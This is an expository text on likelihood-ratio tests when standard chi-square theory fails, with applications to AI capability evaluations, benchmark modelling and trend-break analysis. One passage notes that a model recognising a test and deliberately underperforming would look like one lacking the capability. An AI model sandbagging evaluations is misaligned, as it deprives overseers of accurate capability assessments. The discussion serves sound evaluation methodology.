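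A one-sided test loses the cancellation of errors that helps a two-sided test. It relies on the signed square root of T, whose approximation error shrinks only like 1/√n, according to Brazzale and Mameli. Since there are so few possible results and the exact calculation takes one line, there is little reason to approximate.

The 5% level is a choice. Kaur derives the required evidence from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse and the evaluator starts from even odds, a clean result has to lower the odds of the unsafe rate by a factor of 100. This takes 915 clean prompts when distinguishing a 1% harm rate from 0.5%, and 92,097 when distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005%. Kaur argues that at still lower rates, regulators should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

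Reversing the hypotheses also changes the effect of a bad test. If a software fault prevents every success, the evaluator has no finding under the usual null hypothesis, but under the reversed one the run of failures leads the evaluator to conclude that the model lacks the capability. A model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose would produce the same result. Under the reversed hypotheses, a developer who wants a quick release also has little incentive to look for better prompts or tools.

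One safeguard is to run a positive control, a model known to have the capability, through the same procedure. Kaur considers the control's success rate essential for interpreting a clean result and notes that developers almost never report it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, which makes it a partial control. Its successes show that GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail because the task was impossible, but they do not show that Sol had enough time.

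Developers can also reverse the burden of proof without a formal test. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased, based on early evaluations. OpenAI tightened its security controls and, while testing continued, paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet them. In December, Constantin reports, the AI Security Institute said its own results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had waited until it could reject the hypothesis that the capability was absent, it would have tightened its controls later.

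## Several parameters at their limits, including variance components

An evaluator may look for several dangerous capabilities at once. The null hypothesis that a model has none of them sets several parameters to zero, the lowest value each can take. With one such parameter, Chernoff's mixture and its cut-off of 2.71 apply in large samples. With two or more, the reference distribution also depends on how the parameter estimates are correlated.

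### T as a difference between two distances

Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, worked out the general case with geometry much like that behind Wilks' theorem. Imagine the estimates that the evaluator would get if parameters could go below their limits, and treat them as the coordinates of a point. With suitable rescaling, these coordinates are independent standard normal variables centred on the true value. The log-likelihood falls with the squared distance from the point, so in large samples

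T = (squared distance from the point to the null region) − (squared distance from the point to the allowed region)

The allowed region contains every parameter value that the full model permits. Under Wilks' conditions, this region is the whole space, so the second distance is zero. When the true value lies on a boundary, the region's shape near that value determines the distribution of T.

Suppose a model takes a virology exam and a separate hacking exam, each with a known floor rate. Its real ability on each exam is zero or more, so the allowed region is a quarter of the plane. The null region is the corner, where both abilities are zero. If they are, the random point is equally likely to land in any quarter:

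- Both coordinates are positive (probability 1/4). The point is inside the allowed region, so T is its squared distance from the corner, which has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom.
- Only one coordinate is positive (probability 1/2). The nearest allowed point is on an edge, and T is the square of the positive coordinate, with one degree of freedom.
- Both coordinates are negative (probability 1/4). The nearest allowed point is the corner itself, so T is zero.

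Statisticians call the resulting distribution a chi-square mixture, or chi-bar-square. For a positive cut-off c,

P(T > c) = ½ × P(chi-square with one degree of freedom > c) + ¼ × P(chi-square with two degrees of freedom > c)

The 5% cut-off is 4.23. Using the ordinary cut-off for two degrees of freedom, 5.99, would give the test a size of 2.0%, and using the one-parameter cut-off of 2.71 would give it a size of 11.5%.

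If each exam has 100 four-option questions and the model scores 32 and 31, the exams contribute 2.47 and 1.83 to T. Neither reaches the single-exam cutoff of 2.71, but their total of 4.30 exceeds the two-exam cutoff of 4.23 (p = 0.048). The ordinary chi-square distribution would give a p-value of 0.12.

With more independent capabilities, the weights follow the binomial distribution. For three capabilities, the weights are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 on chi-square distributions with zero, one, two and three degrees of freedom, and the 5% cut-off is 5.43 instead of 7.81.

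These weights are large-sample values. With two sets of 20 items and a floor of 5%, a model without either capability gives T = 0 about 54% of the time, not 25%. The test that rejects when T exceeds 4.23 then has a size of 3.5%.

### How correlation changes the weights

The component with two degrees of freedom arises when both unrestricted estimates are positive. If ρ is their correlation, this happens with probability

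1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The weight on one degree of freedom stays at one half, and T is zero the rest of the time.

| Correlation | Weight on T = 0 | One degree of freedom | Two degrees of freedom | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2.71 |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3.82 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4.23 |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 4.58 |
| Near 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.14 |

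As the correlation approaches −1, the two estimates are almost never both positive, and the cut-off falls to the one-parameter value of 2.71.

The sign of the correlation is easy to get wrong. Self and Liang stated the weights in terms of the Fisher information matrix, whose off-diagonal entry has the opposite sign to the correlation between the estimates. Kopylev and Sinha (2011) appeared to contradict them by swapping two of the weights. Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin showed in *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) that the results agree once the sign is right. An evaluator who made this mistake with a correlation of 0.5 would use a critical value of 3.82 instead of 4.58, and the test would have a size of 7.5%.

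The choice of which quantities to estimate can even change the sign of the correlation. In *The asymptotic distribution of the likelihood ratio test statistic*, Bertinelli Salucci, Reiersrud and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 particle-physics experiments with background events but neither of two possible signals. The ordinary chi-square distribution was too conservative, and the one-parameter mixture was too liberal. When the background was known, the estimated signals had a correlation of −0.37, because the same excess events could be attributed to either one. When the analysis also estimated the background's size and shape, the correlation was 0.55. By the formula above, this change raises the cut-off from 3.94 to 4.61.

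The same thing can happen in an AI evaluation. If either of two skills is enough to solve some of the tasks, a success on those tasks can be attributed to either skill, so the two estimates tend to be negatively correlated. If the evaluator estimates a shared floor from control items, an error in the floor shifts both estimates in the same direction. If there are as many control items as items for each skill, the correlation is 0.5.

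### A nuisance parameter at zero

An evaluator may want to test for only one of two skills while allowing for the other. The null region is then an edge of the allowed region instead of its corner. The other skill's parameter is a nuisance parameter, and if that skill is also absent, its parameter is on the boundary too.

Self and Liang concluded that the limiting distribution of T is not a chi-square mixture in this case. Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin attribute part of that conclusion to an error in the 1987 paper, which included negative values of the nuisance parameter in the allowed region. With the correct region, the limit is a chi-square mixture if the correlation ρ is zero or positive. The mixture has weight one half on one degree of freedom, arcsin(ρ)/(2π) on two, and the rest on zero.

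If the correlation is negative, the limit is not a chi-square mixture. The rescaled allowed region is then a wedge narrower than a right angle. For some points outside the wedge, the nearest allowed point is partway along one edge and the nearest null point is partway along the other. For these points, T, the difference between the two squared distances, doesn't reduce to a sum of squared normal variables.

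Suppose a physicist in the two-signal experiment tests for one signal with the one-parameter cut-off of 2.71 and treats the other signal as a nuisance parameter. The test's size is about 3.4% if the background is known and 7.4% if the physicist has to estimate it.

Self and Liang also warn that a nuisance parameter merely close to its limit can cause similar problems. As one remedy, they suggest calculating the critical value for every parameter value that the null hypothesis allows and using the largest.

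### Task difficulty as a random effect

Parameters at zero also arise when evaluators model differences in difficulty between tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend a regression for this purpose in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included (generalised accuracy).

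Estimates of generalised accuracy are more uncertain than those of benchmark accuracy because they depend on which questions the benchmark contains. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

The regression is a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the log-odds that model m passes item i are

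βₘ + uᵢ

where βₘ is the model's ability and uᵢ is the item's easiness. The analyst treats the uᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². This variance component replaces the separate parameter for every item that doubled T in the paired comparison.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The regression can separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. NIST reports that the models were more consistent on each table question, but that their performance varied more between table questions. The method provides this detail and greater precision, but it needs more assumptions than a simple average.

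### Testing a variance and testing a difference

The hypothesis that all items are equally difficult is σ² = 0. This is a boundary test because a variance cannot be negative. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks five times each and passes 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 3, 3 and 2 runs. The variance of these counts is 0.65. If every task had a 50% pass rate, the binomial variance would be 1.25. The counts vary less than chance alone would suggest, so the best allowed estimate of σ² is zero and T is zero.

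The one-parameter mixture applies when there are many independent tasks. Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020), in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables*, simulated 5,000 datasets, each with 200 groups of 20 normally distributed observations and no true differences between groups. The distribution of T was very close to the mixture and far from the ordinary chi-square distribution.

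Even in the same regression, a test of whether two AI models have the same ability does not set the difference β_A − β_B at a limit, because the difference can be positive or negative. If σ² is clearly above zero and there are enough items, Wilks' theorem applies and the cut-off is 3.84.

If σ² is zero, the test has a nuisance parameter on the boundary. T still has its chi-square limit if every item is run the same number of times on both models. Swapping the models then reverses the sign of the difference but leaves the variance unchanged, so the two estimates are uncorrelated. In less balanced designs the estimates can be correlated, but the distance formula gives a size of at most about 6.2% for a two-sided test with one variance at zero.

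Tests of one variance are more prone to error when another variance is zero. For example, an evaluator might test whether domains differ in difficulty when tasks within each domain are equally difficult. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) notes that a standard type of confidence interval for one variance component often has the wrong coverage when others are near zero.

### Too few tasks

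The mixture can also fail when there is only one variance component. In *Likelihood ratio tests in linear mixed models with one variance component*, Crainiceanu and Ruppert (2004) explain why the mixture had been a poor approximation in simulations. For these linear mixed models, Self and Liang's theory applies only if the data divide into many independent groups with the same distribution. An evaluation with five tasks has only five groups, even if a model attempts each task many times.

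For normally distributed scores and equal numbers of runs, the error has an exact formula. Bruyns (1999), in *A Comparison of Variance Component Tests*, compares the likelihood ratio test with the F test, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. With J groups, T is zero whenever F is at most J/(J − 1). The F distribution therefore gives the probability that T is zero, shown here beside Bruyns's sizes for nominal 5% tests with five runs per task:

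| Tasks | Probability that T = 0 | Size with 3.84 | Size with 2.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 62% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 59% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 55% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

More runs per task do not help. With five tasks and 50 runs of each, T is zero 71% of the time, and the test that rejects when T exceeds 2.71 has a size of 1.7%.

A conservative test of this kind often misses real differences between tasks. Suppose such differences account for a fifth of the variance in scores, and a model attempts five tasks ten times each. The exact F test detects them 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the 2.71 cut-off and 37% for 3.84. An evaluator who drops the random effect after a non-significant result will treat repeated runs of one task as if they were separate tasks. It seems safer to keep the random effect whenever the design includes repeated runs, whatever the test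 result.

Large datasets can also have few groups. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 results from 54 models on 1,117 tasks, but the tasks come from only nine benchmarks. The models also share 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. The study estimates its variance components with Bayesian methods and does not rely on T. In a simple balanced design with nine groups and many observations in each, T would be zero about 66% of the time. Crossed designs, in which the same models attempt the same tasks, depart further from the theory because their data do not divide into independent groups.

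Comparisons between variance components are also uncertain. *Testing Linear Combinations of Multiple Variance Components* (Stringer and Negrea, 2026) tested whether two components were equal in several standard datasets with normally distributed outcomes. In one with 60 observations, the estimates were 12.49 and 2.44, yet the p-value was 0.17. In another with 144 observations, a similar pair of estimates gave a p-value close to zero. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from two estimates alone that tasks matter five times as much as domains.

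### One underlying ability or two

Evaluators may also want to know whether the scores of many AI models reflect one general ability or two. They can test this with factor analysis, which explains correlations between scores by unobserved factors. Chen and colleagues simulated 5,000 subjects with six scores each, all generated by one factor. When they tested one factor against two using the ordinary chi-square distribution, they rejected the correct one-factor model 10.8% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. Results were similar for pass/fail items.

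A factor's loadings, which measure its effect on each score, can be positive or negative, so no parameter is on a boundary here. But the second factor affects the correlations only through products of its loadings. When all of them are zero, a small change in one has no first-order effect on the data, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction. Near the null hypothesis, the allowed region is neither a flat space nor a simple wedge. The distance formula still works if it uses the region's true shape, and its result closely matches the simulated distribution in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables*.

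The ordinary chi-square distribution works for testing a one-factor model against an unrestricted model if the sample is large enough. With six pass/fail items, the unrestricted model has a separate probability for each of the 64 possible patterns of results. If only 22 AI models were evaluated, as in the NIST study, at least 42 of those patterns would not appear in the data.

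## Parameters that have no meaning under the null hypothesis

Suppose an evaluator suspects that an AI model has a skill on some questions in a set but not on others. The full statistical model has two unknowns: the share w of questions on which the AI model has the skill, and its success rate s on those questions. On the rest, it succeeds at the floor rate b. The chance that it passes both of two runs on a question is then

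ws² + (1 − w)b²

The null hypothesis is that the model has the skill nowhere, so w = 0. The term with s then vanishes, so every value of s gives the same predictions. Wilks' proof assumes that each estimate converges to a true value, but s has no true value under the null hypothesis. Its estimate is whichever value makes the noise look most like a skill.

In effect, the evaluator tests for a skill with a success rate s of 30%, then 31%, and so on, and reports the largest result as T. T therefore tends to be larger than the statistic for a single fixed s, so the usual cut-off for a fixed s is too low.

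For example, a model attempts 40 four-option questions twice each, with the options reshuffled so that guesses are independent and b is 25%. It gets 5 questions right both times, 17 once and 18 never. Guessing would give 2.5, 15 and 22.5 on average. In the best fit, the model has the skill on 41% of the questions and answers those correctly 46% of the time, and T is 3.15. If the evaluator had fixed s at 46% in advance, only w would be free, and Chernoff's boundary mixture would give a p-value of 0.038. Allowing for the search over s raises the p-value to 0.067.

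### The distribution of a maximum

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Fix s at one value. Only w is left to estimate, and T(s) follows the one-parameter mixture in large samples.
2. Compute T(s) for every s from the floor rate to 100%.
3. Take the largest value, which is T.
4. Find how often that maximum exceeds a cut-off c under the null hypothesis.

The last step is hard because values of T(s) for neighbouring success rates are highly correlated. Treating them as separate tests and dividing the 5% among them would be far too strict. Robert Davies published a better method in 1977 and 1987. If the curve T(s) exceeds c anywhere, it either starts above c or crosses c from below. The probability of exceeding c is therefore at most the probability of starting above it plus the expected number of upward crossings. This bound is close to the true probability when c is high, because a curve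 that crosses a high level once rarely does so again.

Gross and Vitells adapted this idea for particle physicists, who often search for a particle of unknown mass. High crossings are too rare to count cheaply in simulations, so they count crossings of a low level c₀ and scale the result. Algeri and colleagues give their formula for an effect that can be positive or negative:

P(max T > c) ≈ P(chi-square with one degree of freedom > c) + N(c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

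N(c₀) is the average number of upward crossings of c₀ in data simulated under the null hypothesis. At lower values of c, the right-hand side is an upper limit, so the formula may understate the significance of a finding but will not exaggerate it. If the effect cannot be negative, as with w, the chi-square term is halved.

With five runs per question and a floor of 25%, T(s) crosses the level 1 from below 0.18 times on average. For c = 4.44, the formula gives 0.018 + 0.18 × e^(−1.72), or about 0.05, so 4.44 is the 5% cut-off. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives these large-sample figures:

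| Runs per question | 5% cut-off | Size with 2.71 | Size with 3.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 4.44 | up to 12.7% | up to 6.9% |
| 20 | 5.62 | up to 22.7% | up to 12.5% |

With one run per question, the data depend only on the overall pass rate, b + w(s − b). A common weak skill and a rare strong one can produce the same rate, so there is nothing to search over and the cutoff of 2.71 is correct. Repeated runs help distinguish the two, because a rare strong skill concentrates the passes on a few questions, but they also create more ways that random variation can resemble a skill. The ordinary cutoff of 3.84 is nearly right for two runs, but only because ignoring the boundary makes the cutoff too high, ignoring the search makes it too low, and the two errors nearly cancel.

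This test breaks three of Wilks' conditions at once. The success rate s is unidentified, w is on its boundary, and the Fisher information about w is zero at s = b, because a skill no better than guessing does not change the distribution of the data. Earlier theory mostly treated these failures separately or in particular models. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for the combination. T converges to the maximum of a random curve whose height at each fixed s follows a chi-square mixture. If the likelihood is smooth enough, isolated points with zero information complicate the proof but do not change the form of the limit. The theorem covers change points and mixtures, and includes Davies' setting as a special case. It does not give a single table of cut-offs for all designs, because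 the correlations along the curve vary between designs.

### When rewriting the model is enough

Evaluators often describe how success falls with task length by a curve such as

log-odds of success = a(ln h − ln t)

where t is the task's length, a is the slope and h is the midpoint, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a is zero, h disappears from the formula. This looks like the hidden-skill problem, but it mostly comes from the way the formula is written.

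If we write α for a ln h, the curve becomes α − a ln t, which is an ordinary logistic regression. The hypothesis that length has no effect is then a = 0 with α free. Both parameters are identifiable, and T has its usual chi-square limit with one degree of freedom. Ekvall and colleagues make the same argument about polar coordinates, which locate a point by its distance and angle from a centre. The angle has no meaning at the centre, but switching to these coordinates does not change the distribution of T.

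Setting a = 0 in the original formula fixes the success rate at 50% for every length, which is two restrictions instead of one. If the true success rate is 50% at every length, and the midpoint and the sign of the slope are unrestricted, T has two degrees of freedom, and a cut-off of 3.84 gives a size of 14.7%. If the true success rate is 20% at every length, the test will reject once the sample is large enough, even though length has no effect.

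Rewriting does not help if the curve falls from one unknown level to another, for example from 80% on short tasks to 30% on long ones. If the two levels are equal, the curve is flat and its midpoint and steepness have no meaning, so the evaluator is again searching for the place where noise looks most like a drop.

### A break at an unknown date

The same problem arises when analysts test whether AI progress has sped up by comparing a straight trend with one that bends at some date. If the slope never changed, the bend date has no meaning.

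Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this comparison to the group's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The analysis used 17 models that each set a new record between December 2021 and November 2025. It tested 5,000 candidate dates and selected 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. Progress was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

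Epoch AI did not set a significance threshold. It compared the trends by AIC and BIC, two scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters, with lower values being better. The AIC was 43.6 for the bent trend and 48.8 for the straight one, which corresponds to a T of about 9.2. The p-value depends heavily on the reference distribution:

| Reference distribution | p-value |
|---|---|
| Chi-square, one degree of freedom (date known in advance) | 0.0025 |
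| Chi-square, two degrees of freedom (date counted as an ordinary parameter) | 0.010 |
| Exact test for 17 points, date known in advance | 0.007 |
| Davies' method for 17 points, date unknown | 0.042 |

The last row applies the crossing argument to the actual release dates, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. The 5% cut-off for T is then about 8.7, well above 3.84 and 5.99. It would still be about 6.7 with many more points spread over the same dates. The acceleration is still significant at the 5% level after this correction, but only narrowly, and the assumptions are generous. The points are not independent, because each record has to beat the last. Four of the 17 points fall in the first 14 weeks, when the index rose from 104 to 119, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are uncertain.

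BIC could still select the bent trend up to 17% of the time if the true trend were straight, because with 17 points it does so whenever T exceeds 5.67. Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times, and the bent trend had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. That percentage measures how stable the result is, but not how often a straight trend would produce it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, counted a change as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled. Its own break in April 2024 fell just short, at 1.95 times. This rule concerns the size of the change and gives no p-value. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently AI models choose and interpret experiments. They fitted separate trends before and after the release of GPT-5.2. The doubling time of their efficiency measure fell from 14 months to 3, but the models'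 final scores, regardless of computing time, showed no acceleration. If Jaffe and Sherburn chose the GPT-5.2 release because the data seemed to bend there, an ordinary test of the break would be too lenient, for the same reason that 3.84 is too low for a maximised T.

Economists have dealt with this problem for decades when testing for breaks at unknown dates. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes the standard approach, which takes the largest F or Wald statistic over all candidate dates and compares it with the distribution of that maximum. It cites Donald Andrews' 1993 work for the Wald version with a single break. Testing in sequence for up to five breaks at a 1% level each time keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

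Even a correct test can mislead if the true trend is a smooth curve. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that the break test rejects a straight line with probability approaching one if the trend is, for example, quadratic. Two straight segments fit a curve better than one, wherever they join. So although a rejection is good evidence that progress was not linear, it is poor evidence that anything happened in April 2024.

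Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend, including smooth curves, on how well they predicted later data. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning models and all other models fit those three best, although several smooth curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI describes its method for identifying close contenders as approximate and not a formal test. Splitting models by type removes the need to search for a date when the trend changed, but this is an advantage only if nobody chose the split by looking at the same scores.

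### Mixtures that behave even worse

The hidden-skill model is a mixture in which each question comes from one of two groups and the evaluator cannot see which. T has a usable limit with pass/fail data and a fixed number of runs, but may not have one with graded scores.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution with known mean and variance, and the alternative adds a second group with the same variance and an unknown mean. If that mean can be any number, T grows without limit, roughly in proportion to log log n. This growth is slow enough that a simulation could easily miss it. Brazzale and Mameli warn that simulating the limiting distribution is "totally misleading" when T diverges, although simulation at the actual sample size can still work. Restricting the second mean to a plausible range before seeing the data prevents the divergence.

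The opposite can happen when both groups are fully known and only the share is free. Battey, McCullagh and Xiang (2026), in *Non-standard boundary behaviour in two-component mixture models*, studied a standard normal group mixed with a heavier-tailed group. They found that the probability of a positive estimated share tends to zero, and so does T. Because the share is identified, Chernoff's mixture would seem to apply, and the estimate would then be positive half the time.

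The estimated share is positive only if the ratio of the two densities, averaged over the data, exceeds 1. Under the null hypothesis, the ratio's expected value is exactly 1, but that expected value depends on very rare, enormous values. Most samples contain none of them, so their average falls below 1. For a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, Battey and colleagues' formula gives a probability of about 0.5/ln n that the estimated share is positive, or 7% for a thousand observations. The ratio's variance and the Fisher information are both infinite, so the central limit theorem does not apply.

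Pass/fail data with a floor above zero cannot do this in the limit, because the ratio is bounded, but a small evaluation can come close. With 40 tasks, two runs each and a floor of 5%, a test for tasks that the model always solves gives a positive T only if the model passes both runs of at least one task. By luck alone, that happens 9.5% of the time, whereas the large-sample theory predicts half.

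### A published mixture test

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2026) used a mixture test to study bias in language models, specifically whether they write differently about queer people in everyday settings. For each of two models, Gemma and Llama, three annotators read 102 texts written for queer personas and 102 for other personas, with identity terms removed, and judged whether each speaker was queer.

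The paper's statistical model assumes that a share p of the texts in each group is ambiguous and that annotators label these texts at random, with equal probability. On the other texts, annotators choose "queer" with probability θ. The paper compares this mixture with a null model without the split, using a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. It notes that p = 0 is on a boundary and that the true distribution of the test statistic is a mixture, but concludes that "the standard approximation is adequate" for its sample sizes.

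The paper describes the null model in two ways. In the main text, annotators toss a coin for every text. In the appendix, they have a single unknown accuracy. The reported values of T show which one the calculation used. Annotators labelled Llama's non-queer texts "queer" about 29% of the time, which matches 90 of 306 labels. Comparing that rate with 50% gives

2 × [90 ln(180/306) + 216 ln(432/306)] = 53.46

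This exactly matches the published value, so the null model was the coin toss. p is unidentified under that hypothesis, because when θ is 50% it makes no difference which texts are ambiguous.

The crossing argument gives a 5% cut-off of about 4.95 for each group of texts. The paper's two degrees of freedom imply a cut-off of 5.99, which has a false-alarm rate of about 2.9%. Under the appendix's null model, with an accuracy other than 50%, the right cut-off for one group would be 2.71, and 5.99 would be even more conservative. The approximation is therefore adequate in that it does not produce too many false alarms, but this is not due to a larger sample. The choice of cut-off hardly matters for these results, because none of the four values of T (225.81, 69.38, 53.46 and 1.77) is near any of these cut-offs.

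The choice of null model matters more. Ghosal and colleagues call the 53.46 a statistical artifact, because the estimated share of ambiguous texts in that group is practically zero. But it is real evidence that annotators were not guessing at random. If the null model instead allowed a single unknown accuracy, T would be about zero, which is consistent with the near-zero share. For the queer texts, the published estimates imply that T against that null model would be roughly 20 for Gemma and 40 for Llama. The paper's main finding, that some of these texts reveal the speaker's identity and others do not, therefore holds up.

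For Gemma's non-queer texts, where T is 1.77, the parameters p and θ are almost unidentified. When the researchers restarted their fitting algorithm 50 times from random values, the estimates of p and θ for this group had standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.18. For the other three groups, the estimates varied by less than one part in ten million. When a likelihood is nearly flat in some direction, where the algorithm stops depends on where it starts.

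That group's result also depends on how the researchers coded the answer "undecided". T is 1.77 if they count it as "queer" and 66.29 if they count it as "non-queer". This coding choice changes the result far more than any choice of reference distribution could.

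## Bounded scores, repeated runs and wrong likelihoods

For independent pass/fail runs with one success rate, the binomial distribution is the only possible likelihood. For graded scores, such as 0.4 for completing two steps out of five, the evaluator has to choose a distribution and may choose the wrong one. The likelihood-ratio statistic T depends on that choice.

### Scores of exactly zero and one

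Suppose models A and B each attempt a separate set of ten tasks. A scores 0 on all ten, while B scores 0 on seven and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the other three. The most familiar choice of distribution for these scores is a normal with a separate mean and variance for each model. A's scores are identical, so its estimated variance is zero. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the normal density at A's mean rises without limit, and so does the likelihood.

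If the null hypothesis gives both models the same mean and variance, T is therefore infinite, although B earned only three partial scores. If the null hypothesis equates only the means, a shared mean of zero makes the null likelihood infinite too, and T is undefined. In that second case, software that keeps each variance above a tiny minimum would report a T of about 3.28, because A's ten zeros in effect fix A's true mean at exactly zero. Using a single variance for both models keeps the likelihood finite and gives T = 3.54 (p = 0.060).

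Fisher's method of counting arrangements also works here and needs no likelihood. In 21% of the ways to divide the 20 scores equally between the models, the gap in means is at least as large as the observed gap.

*Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses* (Kosmidis and Zeileis, 2024) explains that a single score of exactly 0 or 1 rules out fitting a beta distribution by maximum likelihood, however large the sample. The density is proportional to y^(a−1)(1 − y)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape, so at y = 0 it is zero if a is above 1 and infinite if a is below 1. The beta distribution otherwise looks like a better choice, because it covers only the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes.

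A popular workaround replaces each score y with (y + u)/(1 + 2u), where u is 1/(2(n − 1)). A zero then becomes 0.025 in a set of 20 scores and 0.0025 in a set of 200. Kosmidis and Zeileis varied u in a published analysis of 44 children's reading scores, 13 of which were perfect. The evidence for one effect ranged from weak to strong, and it was weakest when the shifted scores were closest to the original scores. Evaluators who use this workaround should at least try several values of u.

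### Extra probability at the ends

A hurdle model treats exact zeros separately. One part gives the probability that a score is above zero, and the other describes the distribution of the positive scores. *A general class of zero-or-one inflated beta regression models* (2011) uses a beta distribution for the second part. If the parts share no parameters, the likelihood factors into one term for each part, and *A New Family of Regression Models for [0,1] Outcome Data* (2023) notes that separate regressions give the same fit. T is then the sum of the statistics for the two parts.

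In the example, the first part compares 0 out of 10 with 3 out of 10 and adds 4.69 to the test statistic. The second part adds nothing, because A has no positive scores to compare with B's. Software that counts one restriction for each part would still use two degrees of freedom and give a p-value of 0.096, while one degree of freedom gives 0.030. Neither is close to the p-value of 0.21 from counting arrangements.

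Hurdle models make sense when zeros have their own cause. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that had to find and operate specialist scientific software. They first recorded whether a completed run beat a trivial answer by some margin, which they took as the sign of a genuine attempt. On tasks where the specialist software outperformed the language model alone, they also measured how much of the gap between the two the run had closed.

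Kosmidis and Zeileis argue that a single process is often more natural for test scores, since a perfect score may only mean that the test was too easy to measure full ability. In a censored model, ability can fall below 0, which the test records as 0, or above 1, which it records as 1. Their version stretches a beta distribution to run from −u to 1 + u before censoring it, and estimates the amount of stretch from the data.

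Both kinds of model raise new boundary questions. If a hurdle is unnecessary, the probability of an exact zero is 0, so a single zero score refutes that hypothesis. The ordinary beta distribution is the stretched one with u = 0, the lowest value u can take. If no score is exactly 0 or 1, Chernoff's mixture can apply to a test of u = 0, but only if a and b are both above 2 (apart from special cases such as a uniform distribution). Otherwise the Fisher information about u is infinite. The software by Kosmidis and Zeileis estimates the logarithm of the average stretch, which has no lower limit, but this only moves the boundary to minus infinity.

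### Rubric scores

Graders often use a few ordered categories, such as "incorrect", "partially correct" and "correct". Averaging them requires assigning each category a value, and the values chosen can decide which model scores higher. If model A is partially correct on every task and model B is correct on half and incorrect on the rest, they tie when partial credit is worth 0.5. A scores higher if it is worth 0.6, and B if it is worth 0.4. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, and that more data cannot fix this.

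An ordinal model avoids the problem by estimating a threshold between each pair of neighbouring categories. The log-odds of a score in a given category or higher equal the AI model's ability minus the threshold just below that category. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* (Kuhn and Couch, 2025) fits such a regression, with a random effect for each task, to the scores of three AI models that each attempted 25 programming tasks three times. The likelihood ratio test gave a p-value of 0.27, which corresponds to a T of 2.60 with two degrees of freedom.

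If no run falls in a category, the thresholds on either side of it merge, which puts an estimate at the edge of its allowed range. This does not change T, because both hypotheses can drop the empty category. The number of thresholds is a bigger concern, since an 11-point rubric needs ten of them and a safety evaluation may have only 20 scores. The simplest ordinal model also assumes that a better AI model has the same advantage at every threshold, which is false in the partial-credit example. The ordinal model does not solve the problem of sparse data either, and it again gives T = 4.69 for A and B with ten tasks each.

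### When the bound itself is unknown

A known limit on scores, such as a maximum of 1, does not by itself invalidate the chi-square approximation, because every parameter value allows the same range of scores, as Wilks' proof requires. The proof does not apply when the evaluator has to estimate the limit.

The simplest case is a score that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. The likelihood of n scores is 1/θⁿ if θ is at least as large as the highest score, M, and zero otherwise. It is therefore greatest at θ = M, where it drops abruptly instead of levelling off. For the null hypothesis that the maximum is θ₀,

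T = 2n ln(θ₀/M)

T exceeds a value t when M is below θ₀e^(−t/(2n)). Each score falls below that point with probability e^(−t/(2n)), so all n of them do with probability

P(T > t) = e^(−t/2)

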